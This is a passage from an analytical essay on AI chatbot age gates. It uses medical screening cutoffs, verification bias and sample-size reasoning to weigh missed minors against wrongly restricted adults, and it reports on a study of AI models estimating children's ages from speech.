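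Roblox's *Moving beyond self reported age* (2026) describes a similar margin. The company looks for users whose behavior suggests they are "significantly" older or younger than their recorded age, so a small discrepancy is presumably not enough. Roblox also requires more confidence before taking actions that would heavily affect a user. If the day's predictions have shifted sharply across the platform, its system withholds them and keeps using the previous results. This is a sensible precaution for a chatbot too, since a faulty update or the first day of the school holidays could otherwise move thousands of people into the wrong mode overnight.

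### When the user's age or the user changes

All the tests above assume that each account belongs to one person who is always a minor or always an adult. Long histories become a problem when this stops being true.

Suppose an adult uses an account for 200 sessions and then gives it to a 13-year-old. If the operator has kept adding to the running total, it will be about −25 by then. Each of the child's sessions raises it by 0.125, so it will take about 236 sessions to reach the upper bound. CUSUM, a method E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this delay by never letting the total fall below zero, so the operator would detect the change after about 33 sessions.

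The drawback is that old evidence no longer protects adults from a run of unlucky sessions. With the same upper bound, an adult would face a false alarm about once every 1,300 sessions, and 24% of adults who chat daily would be flagged within a year. Raising the bound reduces false alarms but always delays detection of a new user. Raising it from 4.55 to about 7.8 would lower the share of daily users wrongly flagged within a year to 1%, but detecting the child would then take about 59 sessions.

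Roblox continues to assess accounts after a selfie check, partly because an older user may hand their account to a younger sibling. OpenAI stops age prediction once a ChatGPT user has verified their age. This spares verified adults further false alarms and gives people a reason to verify, but the classifier can't detect when a parent's verified account later passes to a child. A compromise would be to keep checking verified accounts with a much higher threshold, and to ask flagged users to verify again instead of restricting them immediately.

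Shared accounts are harder because no single mode is right for everyone who uses them. If a 12-year-old is the user in a quarter of the sessions on a parent's account, the total still falls by 0.06 per session on average, and the account ends up in full mode. Restricting it would put the parent in the wrong mode for the other three-quarters of the sessions. Separate profiles would solve this for families that use them. For other families, the model can apply the protections for a single session when the conversation contains strong evidence that the user is a child, such as a mention of being in sixth grade.

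Birthdays are more predictable, but a user doesn't start writing differently on the day they turn 18. After 100 sessions as a minor, the running total would be about 12.5. Even if the user immediately began to behave like an average adult, it would take about another 124 sessions to reach the lower bound. A verified date of birth avoids this delay, and OpenAI uses one, when it has it, to move accounts out of teen mode.

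For everyone else, the operator can store an estimated age and the date of the estimate instead of a label. If the estimate is 16.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, the chance that the user is an adult is 16%. It rises to 37% after one year and 63% after two, even if the user hasn't opened the app.

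## What medical screening programmes learned about cutoffs

Health services were choosing cutoffs for imperfect tests long before age gates existed. In medical *screening*, they offer a test to people who have no symptoms and have not asked for one. *Neonatal and carrier screening for rare diseases* states that screening should do more good than harm. Most people who take the test are healthy, the first test makes mistakes, and the follow-up test is more accurate but costs more. An age gate with a second check has much the same structure.

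In 1968 the World Health Organization (WHO) published ten principles for judging a screening program, by Max Wilson and Gunnar Jungner. They took many of them from American work of the 1950s, according to Schielen (2025), in *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization’s Public Health Paper-34*. Each principle has a rough counterpart for an age gate:

| Wilson and Jungner's principle | Counterpart for an age gate |
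|---|---|
| The disease is an important problem | Full mode does serious harm to some minors |
| An accepted treatment exists | Restricted mode prevents much of that harm |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment exist | The second check can handle everyone sent to it |
| The disease has a recognizable early stage | The gate can act before the harm happens |
| A suitable test exists | The classifier separates minors from adults |
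| The public accepts the test | Users accept the classification |
| Doctors understand how the disease develops | The operator knows whether harm builds up or comes from one exposure |
| Doctors agree on whom to treat | The operator has a stated cutoff |
| The cost is in proportion to other care | Checks and restrictions are worth it compared with other ways to protect minors |
| Case-finding continues over time | The operator rescores accounts |

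Only one row is about the accuracy of the first test. Wilson and Jungner drew on a 1961 monograph by Thorner and Remein, who doubted that screening was advisable if finding cases brought no health benefit. They also warned that false positives burden the follow-up service and discredit screening.

### Bowel screening and the supply of colonoscopies

England's bowel screening program posts a home test to people aged 50 to 74 every two years. The test, known as FIT, measures blood in a stool sample in micrograms of hemoglobin per gram (µg/g). The program invites people with results above the cutoff to a follow-up examination, usually a colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel and can remove polyps, growths that may turn into cancer.

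Scotland has used a cutoff of 80 µg/g since it adopted the faecal immunochemical test for bowel cancer in 2017. England adopted the test in 2019 with a cutoff of 120. *Bowel cancer Screening* (2018), from England's advisers on the UK National Screening Committee, had proposed going as low as 20, but starting at a "manageable threshold" because of the workload for colonoscopy and pathology services.

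A 2014 pilot in England referred everyone at or above 20 µg/g, so researchers could work out what higher cutoffs would have missed. The first three columns come from Li, Sharples and colleagues (2020), *Faecal immunochemical testing in bowel cancer screening*, and the last is calculated from their counts.

| Cutoff (µg/g) | Sensitivity for cancer | Participants referred | Extra referrals per extra cancer, compared with the row above |
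|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 47.8% | 2.1% | |
| 80 | 58.9% | 2.9% | 23 |
| 40 | 73.3% | 5.2% | 48 |
| 20 | 82.2% | 7.8% | 89 |

At England's cutoff, the test missed more than half of the cancers. The sensitivity figures are partly estimates, because nobody with a test result below 20 had a follow-up and the number of cancers in that group came from a statistical model.

Countries use very different cutoffs for the fecal immunochemical test (FIT), from 8.5 µg/g in Belgium to 120 µg/g in the United Kingdom. *Variation in diagnostic performance of fecal immunochemical test (FIT) by cutoffs* attributes this range essentially to how many colonoscopies each country can carry out. Clark, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Interval cancers in a national colorectal screening programme*, give the same reason for the differences within the UK. A Belgian and an English patient with the same result can therefore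 get different advice even if doctors in both countries consider a missed cancer equally bad.

England began lowering its cutoff to 80 in 2026. The change will take until March 2028 so that screening centers can prepare and recruit staff, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026). The cutoff will then still be four times the target the committee proposed almost ten years earlier.

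A forecast for the health department, *Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test (FIT)* (Whyte and Sun, 2025), shows why England did not lower its cutoff straight to 20. In the table of its results, the last column compares each cutoff with 120 and assumes a program that has been running for decades.

| Cutoff (µg/g) | Positive tests a year | Cancers found | Bleeds and perforations from follow-up | Bowel cancer deaths avoided a year |
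|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 102,600 | 6,300 | 133 | |
| 80 | 139,600 | 7,000 | 182 | 867 |
| 20 | 393,700 | 12,100 | 511 | 3,706 |

The forecast that a cutoff of 80 would find about 660 more cancers than a cutoff of 120 depends on very few cases in the pilot. Whyte and Sun estimated that 38 of the pilot's cancers were above 120 and 42 were above 80, a difference of four. Li and colleagues, who had an updated version of the pilot data, counted 43 and 53, a difference of ten. Their counts would imply about 1,460 more cancers instead of 660.

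NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026) says the change will also save £32 million a year. That closely matches Whyte and Sun's estimate of the saving on cancer treatment alone, so it probably leaves out the cost of the extra colonoscopies. An operator could make the same mistake by counting the harm that a stricter gate prevents but not the appeals it causes.

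Screening colonoscopies also compete with colonoscopies for people who already have symptoms. The recommended cutoff for people with symptoms is only 10 µg/g on the same kind of test, because they are more likely to have cancer and a weaker result is enough to justify a referral. Similarly, an operator can reasonably act on a lower score if a user has mentioned being in eighth grade.

An age gate's second check can run short of capacity too. In the running example, a cutoff of 1.0 leads to about 110,900 appeals. If the operator could process only 60,000, it could raise the cutoff to about 1.46 to match that limit, but 29,500 minors would then go unflagged instead of 15,900. Or it could keep the cutoff at 1.0 and let a little under half of the appeals wait.

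With a cost ratio of 9 and the earlier burden of 0.2 units per attempt, the queue is the better choice because its total harm is about 265,000 units, compared with 311,000 for the higher cutoff. A hospital gains little by referring patients it can't examine, because a referral alone protects nobody. Restricted mode protects a minor immediately, even if nobody is available to hear an appeal. An operator should therefore be more reluctant than a hospital to base its cutoff on capacity, unless the operator locks flagged users out until they pass the check.

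### Both sides of a changed cutoff in lung screening

Lung screening programmes moved their cutoff in the other direction. In the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American study, current and former heavy smokers had a low-dose CT scan each year for three years. More than a quarter of the people without cancer tested positive on the first scan, mostly because many healthy lungs contain small lumps called nodules.

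In 2014 the American College of Radiology released Lung-RADS, a set of rules for classifying these scans. Among other changes, it raised the size at which a nodule counts as positive on a first scan from 4 mm to 6 mm. Pinsky, Gierada and colleagues (2015), in *Performance of Lung-RADS in the National Lung Screening Trial*, applied the new rules to the trial's existing scans:

| | First scan, trial's rules | First scan, Lung-RADS | Later scans, trial's rules | Later scans, Lung-RADS |
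|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 26.6% | 12.8% | 21.8% | 5.3% |
| Sensitivity | 93.5% | 84.9% | 93.8% | 78.6% |
| Miss rate | 6.5% | 15.1% | 6.2% | 21.4% |

On later scans, the new rules cut false alarms by three-quarters but more than tripled the share of cancers missed, so supporters and critics can each cite an accurate figure. *Performance of Lung-RADS in different target populations* describes the increase in missed cancers on the same trial data as slight. That understates the change, because the miss rate more than doubled even on the first scan.

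The tradeoff is easier to judge in counts of people than in percentages. If 1% of people scanned have lung cancer, then for every 10,000 first scans, Lung-RADS would spare about 1,370 people a false alarm and miss about 9 more cancers. That is roughly 160 false alarms avoided per extra miss, compared with about 110 on later scans. Whether this is a good trade depends on how a false alarm affects people and how much a delay harms a patient whose cancer is found at the next scan.

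Most false positives in lung screening lead only to more scans. *The pros and cons of lung cancer screening* reports that 17 in 1,000 people with false positives in the trial had an invasive procedure, such as a needle biopsy. It also cites an analysis suggesting that the new Lung-RADS rules could prevent about one in four of the invasive procedures that follow false positives. The rules removed a larger share of the false positives themselves, at least half, presumably because the small nodules they stopped counting seldom led to an invasive procedure.

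The same can happen when an operator raises its cutoff. The adults it stops flagging are the flagged adults with the lowest scores. If they are also the ones who can most easily clear a second check, for instance because they look well over 25, halving the number of flagged adults will reduce the harm to adults by less than half. An operator announcing a new cutoff should therefore report the changes in missed minors, restricted adults, and adults who stay restricted after appeals.

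Pinsky and colleagues called for careful study of Lung-RADS in practice because they had applied it only to old scans. In three later studies, false-alarm rates with Lung-RADS were still between 10% and 25%, which supported their caution.

### Ten years of mammograms

A woman who has regular mammograms takes the same imperfect test many times. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, used almost 3 million screening mammograms from about 900,000 American women to estimate the chance that a woman without breast cancer would be called back for more tests at least once in ten years. They compared annual screening with screening every two years, and standard digital mammograms with tomosynthesis, a newer three-dimensional kind.

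| | False-positive recalls per mammogram | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, every year | 8.2% | 56.3% |
| Digital, every two years | 9.5% | 38.1% |
| Tomosynthesis, every year | 6.8% | 49.6% |
| Tomosynthesis, every two years | 8.5% | 35.7% |

Over ten years, yearly mammograms give many more women a false alarm than mammograms every two years, because women screened yearly have twice as many tests. Each yearly test is less likely to cause a false alarm, so comparing single tests would make yearly screening look more accurate.

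False alarms build up over repeated tests almost as fast as they would if each test's errors were independent. Independent errors would give at least one false alarm to 57.5% of people under yearly digital screening and 39.3% under screening every two years. An operator that rescores its users therefore can't assume that most of its mistakes will fall on the same few adults.

Screening less often reduced false positives more than changing the machine did. With yearly screening, switching from digital mammograms to tomosynthesis lowered a woman's chance of at least one false positive over ten years by 6.7 percentage points. Switching from yearly to two-yearly digital mammograms lowered it by 18.2 points. Rescoring users less often costs an operator almost nothing, so operators should consider it before paying for a better classifier.

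These results don't establish that screening every two years is better, because Ho and colleagues did not measure how many cancers each schedule found late. Similarly, a chatbot that rescores accounts every three months instead of every month will restrict fewer adults over a year, but it will leave some minors in full mode for longer. A comparison of the two schedules should include both the share of adults restricted at least once a year and the average time a minor spends in full mode.

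In breast screening, about 12% of single digital mammograms lead to a recall, and only 4.4% of those recalls lead to a cancer diagnosis. Many health services accept this positive predictive value, though it is far below the 37% of the running example's gate. A low predictive value is much easier to defend when mistakes are short and mild, and a recall usually ends after some more images. Of the digital mammograms that Ho and colleagues studied, 9.0% led to a false recall, but only 1.2% led to an unnecessary recommendation for a biopsy.

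### HIV testing as fewer people test positive

HIV programmes faced a changing base rate. A wrong HIV diagnosis can put a healthy person on lifelong treatment, so WHO wants at least 99% of positive diagnoses to be correct. No single rapid test meets that standard. Programmes therefore confirm a result that indicates HIV with further tests of different types.

WHO's original rule, from 1997, depended on how common HIV was in a country. Where at least 5% of adults had it, two reactive tests in a row were enough for a diagnosis. Elsewhere, WHO required three. *Treatment-adjusted prevalence to assess HIV testing programmes* (Tippett Barr, Lowrance and colleagues, 2021) explains that this rule stopped working as treatment spread, because most people with HIV already knew they had it and no longer needed a test. In Malawi, the share of people testing positive fell from 13.0% in 2008 to 3.1% in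 2018, although about 9% of adults still had HIV.

They propose a better measure of the base rate, which leaves out everyone already on treatment:

treatment-adjusted prevalence = (adults with HIV − adults on treatment) / (all adults − adults on treatment)

For Malawi in 2019, this gives 215,052 / 10,451,007, or 2.1%. For an age gate, minors who give their real age must also be subtracted. In the running example, this lowered the base rate from 10% to 4.3%.

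As the base rate fell, two tests were no longer enough to meet WHO's target. WHO requires each test to have at least 99% sensitivity and 98% specificity. If tests only just met that standard and their errors were unrelated, two reactive results would be correct 99.7% of the time at Malawi's 2008 rate and 98.7% of the time at its 2018 rate. About 1,800 of the 139,702 people who tested positive in 2018 would then be wrongly diagnosed. A third test would reduce that to fewer than 50.

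Actual programs can do worse. *Performance of national HIV testing algorithms* compared results from 14 national surveys with a confirmatory test. In most countries, more than 98% of positive diagnoses in people aged 15 and over were correct, but the figure was 96.5% in Malawi and 95.1% in Côte d'Ivoire. One possible reason is that two different tests sometimes give the same person the same wrong result.

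WHO's *Consolidated guidelines on HIV testing services, 2019* (2020) advised countries to consider moving to three reactive tests for an HIV diagnosis as the share of people testing positive fell below 5%. The third test adds little work, because only people with two reactive results need it.

Many countries were still slow to change. *Country adoption of WHO 2019 guidance on HIV testing strategies and algorithms* found that 21 of 47 national policies in WHO's African region recommended three tests. Zimbabwe was the only one of the 11 countries with high HIV prevalence whose policy did so. Under the old rule, these 11 countries had the least reason to doubt two tests, but their testing programs had often fallen below the 5% threshold too.

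When the base rate falls, adding a second test can catch more minors than raising the cutoff. If half of the minors in the running example left for the summer, the base rate would fall to 5.3%. If missing a minor counts as 9 times as bad as wrongly restricting an adult, the best cutoff would then rise from 1.0 to 1.35, and the gate would catch 74% of the remaining minors instead of 84%. Keeping the cutoff at 1.0 and requiring the second test described earlier to agree would catch 80% and restrict less than 1% of adults, provided every flagged user took the test.

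WHO also set its 5% line in advance. An operator could do the same, for example by deciding to require a second piece of evidence whenever the estimated base rate falls below 6%. Then, during a wave of complaints, staff would not have to argue about whether a change is needed.

### When a correct diagnosis does no good

Many prostate cancers grow so slowly that the man will die of something else first. Screening can still find them, first with a blood test for a protein called prostate-specific antigen (PSA) and then with a biopsy to confirm the cancer. Finding such a cancer is called *overdiagnosis*, and it can only harm the patient, through worry or treatment he didn't need. Better accuracy alone can't solve this problem, because the diagnosis is already correct.

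The best evidence comes from a trial that began in 1993 in eight European countries and randomly assigned men to screening or no screening. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and Månsson, 2025) reports the results after a median follow-up of 23 years. Deaths from prostate cancer were 13% lower in the screening group, and diagnoses were 30% higher. Screening prevented one death from prostate cancer for every 456 men invited and for every 12 additional men diagnosed.

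That is about 22 deaths prevented and 263 extra diagnoses for every 10,000 men invited. About 11 of every 12 extra diagnoses had not prevented a death from prostate cancer by then. The estimates are fairly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 306 to 943 men invited per death prevented.

The balance of benefits and harms improved with time. After 16 years, screening had prevented one death for every 628 invitations and 18 extra diagnoses. The harms of screening come early and the benefits late, so a shorter trial would have made it look worse. A short trial could also make an age gate look worse if emotional dependence takes years to cause harm, while adults start complaining in the first week.

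A gate can also "overdiagnose". Suppose the classifier correctly flags a 17-year-old who uses a chatbot only for chemistry homework and short stories. Full mode would not have harmed this user, and restricted mode may block a story, yet the gate's accuracy figures count the flag as a success. The benefit formula accounts for such users only if someone measures how much harm restricted mode prevents.

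Comparing flagged minors with missed ones would be a poor way to measure the effect of being flagged. The classifier scores the missed minors as more adult, and they may also differ in how they use the service and how vulnerable they are. Random assignment avoids this problem because chance alone decides who gets which treatment.

An operator could introduce new protections for a random half of its teenage accounts first, or randomly choose the mode for users whose scores are very close to the cutoff, where it has little reason to prefer either mode. It would then compare the groups on outcomes such as crisis messages, time spent on the service late at night, and answers to a wellbeing survey. It could hardly justify giving known 13-year-olds full mode at random.

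Such a trial may need to be large. Suppose that 1% of minors without the protections are seriously harmed in a year, and that the protections prevent 13% of that harm, the same relative reduction as in the prostate trial. The operator would then need about 86,000 minors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the protections prevented half of the harm, about 4,700 in each group would be enough. The service in the running example has 100,000 minors, which is enough for the second trial but not the first. The operators of the largest chatbots could run either.

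Researchers are also trying to reduce overdiagnosis by changing the follow-up. A trial of about 37,000 men in and around Gothenburg is testing whether giving men with high PSA an MRI scan can detect significant cancers while leaving small, harmless ones undiagnosed, according to the University of Gothenburg's *PSA screening reduces prostate cancer mortality in long-term European study*. The scan is meant to help doctors decide which men would benefit from a diagnosis. Most second checks for age don't make that kind of distinction. A passport, for example, shows only that a user is 17. The eating-disorder safeguard mentioned earlier is closer to the MRI scan.

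### Where the analogy fails

A medical screening programme can often rely for years on what it learned in a pilot, because cancers don't change in response to a published cutoff. An age gate's sensitivity can fall after launch even if nobody changes the classifier, because some minors try to pass as adults, so the operator has to keep checking it.

Thorner and Remein described a kind of screening that is closer to an age gate. Employers, armies and life insurers examine applicants to find the healthy ones, and applicants have a motive to hide an illness. In these cases, they wrote, false negatives are very serious "while false positives may not be". A false positive loses the insurer one customer, but it may be serious for the healthy applicant who can't get insurance. An operator that considers only its own losses will likewise underestimate the harm to adults it wrongly restricts.

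Doctors also have better ways to discover screening errors than AI operators do. A colonoscopy or biopsy shows whether most positive results were correct, and many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms. In the first year of Scotland's current bowel test, screening found cancer in 801 people. Clark and colleagues linked test results to the national cancer registry and identified another 548 people whose cancer was diagnosed after a negative result. Every user has an exact age, but an operator rarely sees proof of it for users it didn't flag, and it has no registry to check later for which of them were 15.

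Patients can refuse screening. In England, about 61% of people in their fifties and 71% of those aged 60 to 74 take part in bowel screening when invited. A chatbot's classifier usually judges everyone who hasn't already proved their age, and many users may not know that it exists. Operators therefore have more difficulty meeting Wilson and Jungner's requirement that the public accept the test, and high usage of the service is not evidence that users consent to the classifier.

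Ignoring a false positive also has opposite effects in medical screening and at an age gate. In England in 2023, 24% of people with a positive bowel test did not attend the follow-up. The healthy people among them lost very little, since nobody treats a patient for cancer based on a stool test alone. An age gate restricts flagged users before confirming their age, so an adult who ignores a false flag stays in restricted mode. Its false positives therefore last longer than a screening programme's unless the operator makes them easy to correct.

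The most important difference between medical screening and age gates is who benefits. A woman accepts the risk of a false alarm from a mammogram because she might have cancer herself. She can weigh a false alarm against a missed cancer, with a doctor's help. When an age gate restricts an adult, it does so to protect other people's children, and the adult has no chance of benefiting. Many adults may be willing to accept that, but the relative weights that medicine gives to the two errors can't show that they are.

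## Measuring the error rates of a system in use

An operator that can't look its users up in a registry will probably turn to its appeals, since each successful one usually reveals a false alarm. In the running example, where 60% of the 142,800 restricted adults take the second check and 95% of those pass, the operator learns of 81,400 false alarms, or 57% of the total. But it can't tell how many restricted adults didn't appeal, so a rise in appeals might mean that the classifier has got worse or that the appeal button has become easier to find.

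Appeals are also a biased sample of flagged users. In the example, only 30% of flagged minors appeal, so about three-quarters of appeals succeed. An operator that treated appeals as representative would conclude that only about a quarter of its flags were correct, when the true figure is 37%.

An operator learns almost nothing from appeals about the 15,900 missed minors, because they have no reason to appeal. It could miss half of the minors on its service without receiving a complaint from any of them.

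### Verification bias

Medical researchers face the same problem when most of the people who get the definitive follow-up test had a positive first test. They call the resulting distortion *verification bias*. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer.

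Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But the 40 biopsied people with normal scans represent 400 people, who probably have about 50 cancers among them. The corrected sensitivity is 57%.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published this correction in 1983. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes it, the method uses the proportions among verified people to calculate the expected numbers among everyone else. For an age gate, the formula is

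sensitivity = F × f / (F × f + U × u)

where F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged accounts, and f and u are the shares of minors among the verified accounts in each group. Suppose the operator in the running example verifies 1,000 randomly chosen accounts from each group:

| | All accounts | Verified minors | Verified adults | Estimated minors | Estimated adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
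| Flagged | 226,900 | 371 | 629 | 84,200 | 142,700 |
| Not flagged | 773,100 | 21 | 979 | 16,200 | 756,900 |

Counting only the verified accounts would give a sensitivity of 95% (371/392) and a specificity of 61% (979/1,608). The corrected figures, 84% for both, are right.

The correction works only if the operator's choice of whom to verify depends on the flag and nothing else related to age. In an example from Alonzo that meets this condition, the positive predictive value is 47% both in the full data and among verified patients. Voluntary appeals don't meet it, because flagged adults are more likely to appeal than flagged minors. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that predictive values are also biased when the condition isn't met. The operator therefore has to choose which accounts to verify at random within each group.

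Another mistake is to check flagged users' documents but accept unflagged users' stated birth dates. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* calls this differential verification, where different people get different reference tests. Every missed minor who gave an adult's birth date would count as a correctly classified adult, so the measured miss rate could be close to zero.

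Even with random selection, the estimate depends heavily on the 21 minors found among the unflagged accounts. The 95% confidence interval for that count runs from about 13 to 32, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 77% to 89%. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% were verified. The true area under the ROC curve was 0.750, but the corrected estimates from five runs ranged from 0.550 to 0.852. Each run had between zero and four false negatives.

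Published research shows the same fragility. A study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no false negatives, and finding just one would have lowered the figure to 70%. By contrast, a heart disease study found 32 false negatives, and finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed its corrected sensitivity of 65% by only about three points. An operator should therefore verify more unflagged accounts than flagged ones, and judge the sample's reliability by how many missed minors it contains.

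### Where true ages come from

An operator has several possible sources of true ages, each of which leaves some people out:

| Source | What it can measure | Whom it leaves out | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who state a teenager's age | Miss rate | Minors who claim to be adults | Miss rate too low |
| Teenagers linked to a parent's account | Miss rate | Teenagers who don't link accounts | Miss rate too low |
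| Adults who have verified their age | False-alarm rate | Adults who never verify | Too high if most verified after a flag |
| Recruited panel | Both | People unwilling to share account data | Hard to predict |
| Random verification | Both | People who refuse | Miss rate too low |

To test the classifier on users who say they are minors, the operator has to hide their stated age from it, because the stated age would make them easy to classify. A link to a parent's account is only slightly better evidence of age than a stated age. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, OpenAI doesn't verify parental permission at signup, and a teenager can unlink the accounts at any time.

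Verified adults are a poor sample for measuring error rates if most of them verified to lift a restriction, because the classifier had wrongly flagged everyone who did so. Adults who verified before being flagged are more useful, though they may differ from other adults. An operator that stops scoring accounts after verification, as OpenAI does, can use only the scores it calculated beforehand.

A recruited panel can include minors who gave a false birth date. The operator could pay families to take part with their existing accounts, confirm each teenager's age with a parent, and score the accounts without changing anyone's mode. The panel also needs a varied group of adults. Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026) describes software trained to recognize visual patterns suggesting that someone underage is in a photo. Such software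 could falsely flag parents who post pictures of their children, and the operator would miss those errors if the adults on the panel were all childless students.

Refusals can bias the results of random verification, which otherwise looks like the best source of data. Suppose the operator asks 1,000 unflagged users for proof of age, 700 provide it and 10 of them are minors. If the other 300 are similar, 1.4% of unflagged users are minors. If one in ten of the refusers is a minor, the share is 4%, almost three times as high. Missed minors have the best reason to refuse, since the operator will probably restrict them if it learns their age. Paying people to take part would help, as would making a better offer to a random subset of those who refuse.

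All of these sources depend on accounts. In August 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute wrote that nobody outside OpenAI knew how well the company detected teenagers who were logged out. The error rate for these users needs a separate test because they have no account history to score.

### How many people to test

An operator needs to test a gate on about 300 verified minors, with no misses, to show with 95% confidence that the gate's miss rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of the gate catching all of 299 randomly chosen minors would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. If the gate misses one minor, the operator needs a sample of 473, and if it misses two, 628. As a rule of thumb, if a gate misses none of n minors, its true miss rate is probably below 3/n.

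Three hundred is a minimum, and a good gate could easily fail such a small test. A gate with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of checking 299 minors without a miss. Its operator would need to test around 2,000 minors, and allow for a few misses, to have about an 80% chance of demonstrating a rate below 1%.

Only separate people count towards these totals. The Youth AI Safety Institute's test of false adult accounts included more than 160 chats but only "several" accounts. If there were five, a classifier that catches 45% of such minors within a week would miss all five about 5% of the time. The test is good evidence that ChatGPT can overlook a user who says they are 13, but not of how often it does.

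### Results for each year of age

A single miss rate depends on the mix of ages in the sample. Suppose a classifier has these miss rates:

| Age | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 2% | 4% | 8% | 18% | 40% |

With equal numbers of each age from 13 to 17, the overall miss rate is 14.4%. If 40% of the sample are 13 and only 8% are 17, with the shares falling steadily in between, it can be as low as 8.4%. If that mix is reversed, it is 22.3%. An operator could therefore more than halve its reported miss rate by switching from the older sample to the younger one, without changing the classifier.

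An average can also hide a high false-alarm rate among young adults. If 18-year-olds are 3% of a service's adults, the gate could restrict 60% of them and still have an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. Users aged 17 and 18 are the hardest to classify, and the operator needs a separate error rate for each age to understand how its cutoff affects users near the legal boundary.

Reporting by age requires a larger sample. New York's limits for social media platforms allow a miss rate of 1% at age 13 and 15% at age 17. To have about an 80% chance of showing compliance, a test would need roughly 280 17-year-olds if the method misses 10% of them, and the 2,000 13-year-olds calculated above if it misses 0.5%. The younger sample has to be larger because misses are so rare at that age.

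### A test of age estimation from speech

Many of these measurement problems arose in the November 2026 study by Stewart and colleagues, the source of the earlier figures on repeated attempts. They tested three families of AI models on two collections of recordings of American children, all under 13. One collection had 28 children aged 5 to 10 talking to a voice assistant. The other was a set of classroom science conversations, from which they randomly chose 250 children aged roughly 8 to 11.

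For each recording, they asked whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was. They asked each question three times. The table shows the share of the models' usable answers that wrongly classified a child as over 13.

| Recordings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Audio Preview | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 5–10, scripted, 6 seconds | 3.6% | – | 23.8% |
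| Ages 5–10, spontaneous, 6 seconds | 9.5% | – | 39.5% |
| Ages 5–10, nine noise conditions | 6.1% | – | 17.4% |
| Ages 8–11, 30 seconds | 11.6% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Ages 8–11, 6 seconds | 15.5% | 42.5% | 29.7% |

Only three of the twelve results met the 5% limit that Stewart and colleagues had set. All three models also estimated that some children were over 18. Gemini's age estimates rose with the children's real ages, but on the scripted recordings they were off by 1.5 years on average, compared with 1.1 years if it had guessed 7 for every child.

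Two of the models, Gemini and GPT-4o, misjudged children as over 13 much more often from text than from sound. Given transcripts of the 30-second recordings, each made this mistake for more than half of the children. Given the recordings themselves, Gemini made it 11.6% of the time and GPT-4o 2.5%. A voice product that transcribes speech before passing it to a model loses the advantage of sound. These figures don't predict the error rate of a text chatbot, which has more evidence than half a minute of classroom talk.

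#### Faults that raised no alarm

In the first round of tests, Gemini estimated that the younger children were 36.8 years old on average, when their true average was 7.4. It said children had the resonant voices of mature adults. The cause was version 0.4.0 of a Google software library, which converted each recording to text characters twice instead of once before sending it. Gemini received an unreadable string, yet it gave confident age estimates for 70 of 84 clips. With a corrected version of the library, its estimate for one 7-year-old fell from 48 to 7.

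Stewart and colleagues spent months looking for the fault. They changed the sampling rate and added background noise, but each experiment sent its audio through the same broken library. They would have found the fault immediately if they had checked that the transmitted data could be turned back into a recording.

In May 2026, while the study was under way, OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview. Its replacement, gpt-audio, refused to answer both yes-or-no questions in all 924 attempts at each. When asked for an age, it sometimes offered to help and requested the clip that Stewart and colleagues had already sent. They couldn't rule out that the audio had never arrived. A developer who had tested an age check on the old model would have had no working check on these recordings after the switch.

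The models' answers were also inconsistent. In 264 of 8,340 pairs of answers (3.2%), a model classified the same speaker as over 18 but not over 13. Nemotron's yes-or-no answers put the speaker over 13 in 39.5% of the spontaneous clips, while its numerical estimates did so in only 8.9%. The pattern reversed on six-second transcripts, where its estimates averaged 22.4 years but its yes-or-no answers put the speaker over 13 only 1.2% of the time.

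None of these faults produced an error message or changed the format of the output, so ordinary software monitoring would have missed them.

#### Counting the missing answers

The 42.5% error rate for GPT-4o covers only the 259 usable answers from 750 attempts. It wrongly put the child over 13 in 110 of them. The other 491 attempts produced 166 refusals, 284 technical errors and 41 unclear responses. A product still has to put those users in one mode or the other:

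| Treatment of the 491 non-answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 110 / 259 | 42.5% |
| Treated as children | 110 / 750 | 14.7% |
| Treated as adults | (110 + 491) / 750 | 80.1% |

Treating non-answers as children gave the lowest error rate, but that doesn't make it the best policy, because the study had no adults who could be wrongly restricted. The same policy would give gpt-audio, which never answered, an error rate of zero even though the model identified no children.

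If a failure to answer is unrelated to age, the user's probability of being a minor stays at the base rate, which is 10% in the running example. The operator should then restrict these users if its cost ratio is above 9 and give them full mode if it is below 9. But failures may depend on age. GPT-4o Audio Preview refused to estimate an age for 81% of the scripted clips from the younger children, but for none of the 30-second classroom clips. The recordings also differed in other ways, so an operator would have to check whether refusals are more common for minors on its own service.

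A published error rate should come with the share of attempts that produced no answer and the mode those users got. Technical errors and refusals are worth counting separately because a retry may fix a technical error but not a refusal.

#### Asking two questions

The rule described earlier, which requires both a yes and an estimated age of at least 13, reduced the audio error rate to zero in five of the twelve combinations of model and recording type. The only two results above 3% were Nemotron's, at 6.6% and 13.8%. The rule did badly on some transcripts. When the text came from six-second clips, Gemini still accepted 41.3% of the children.

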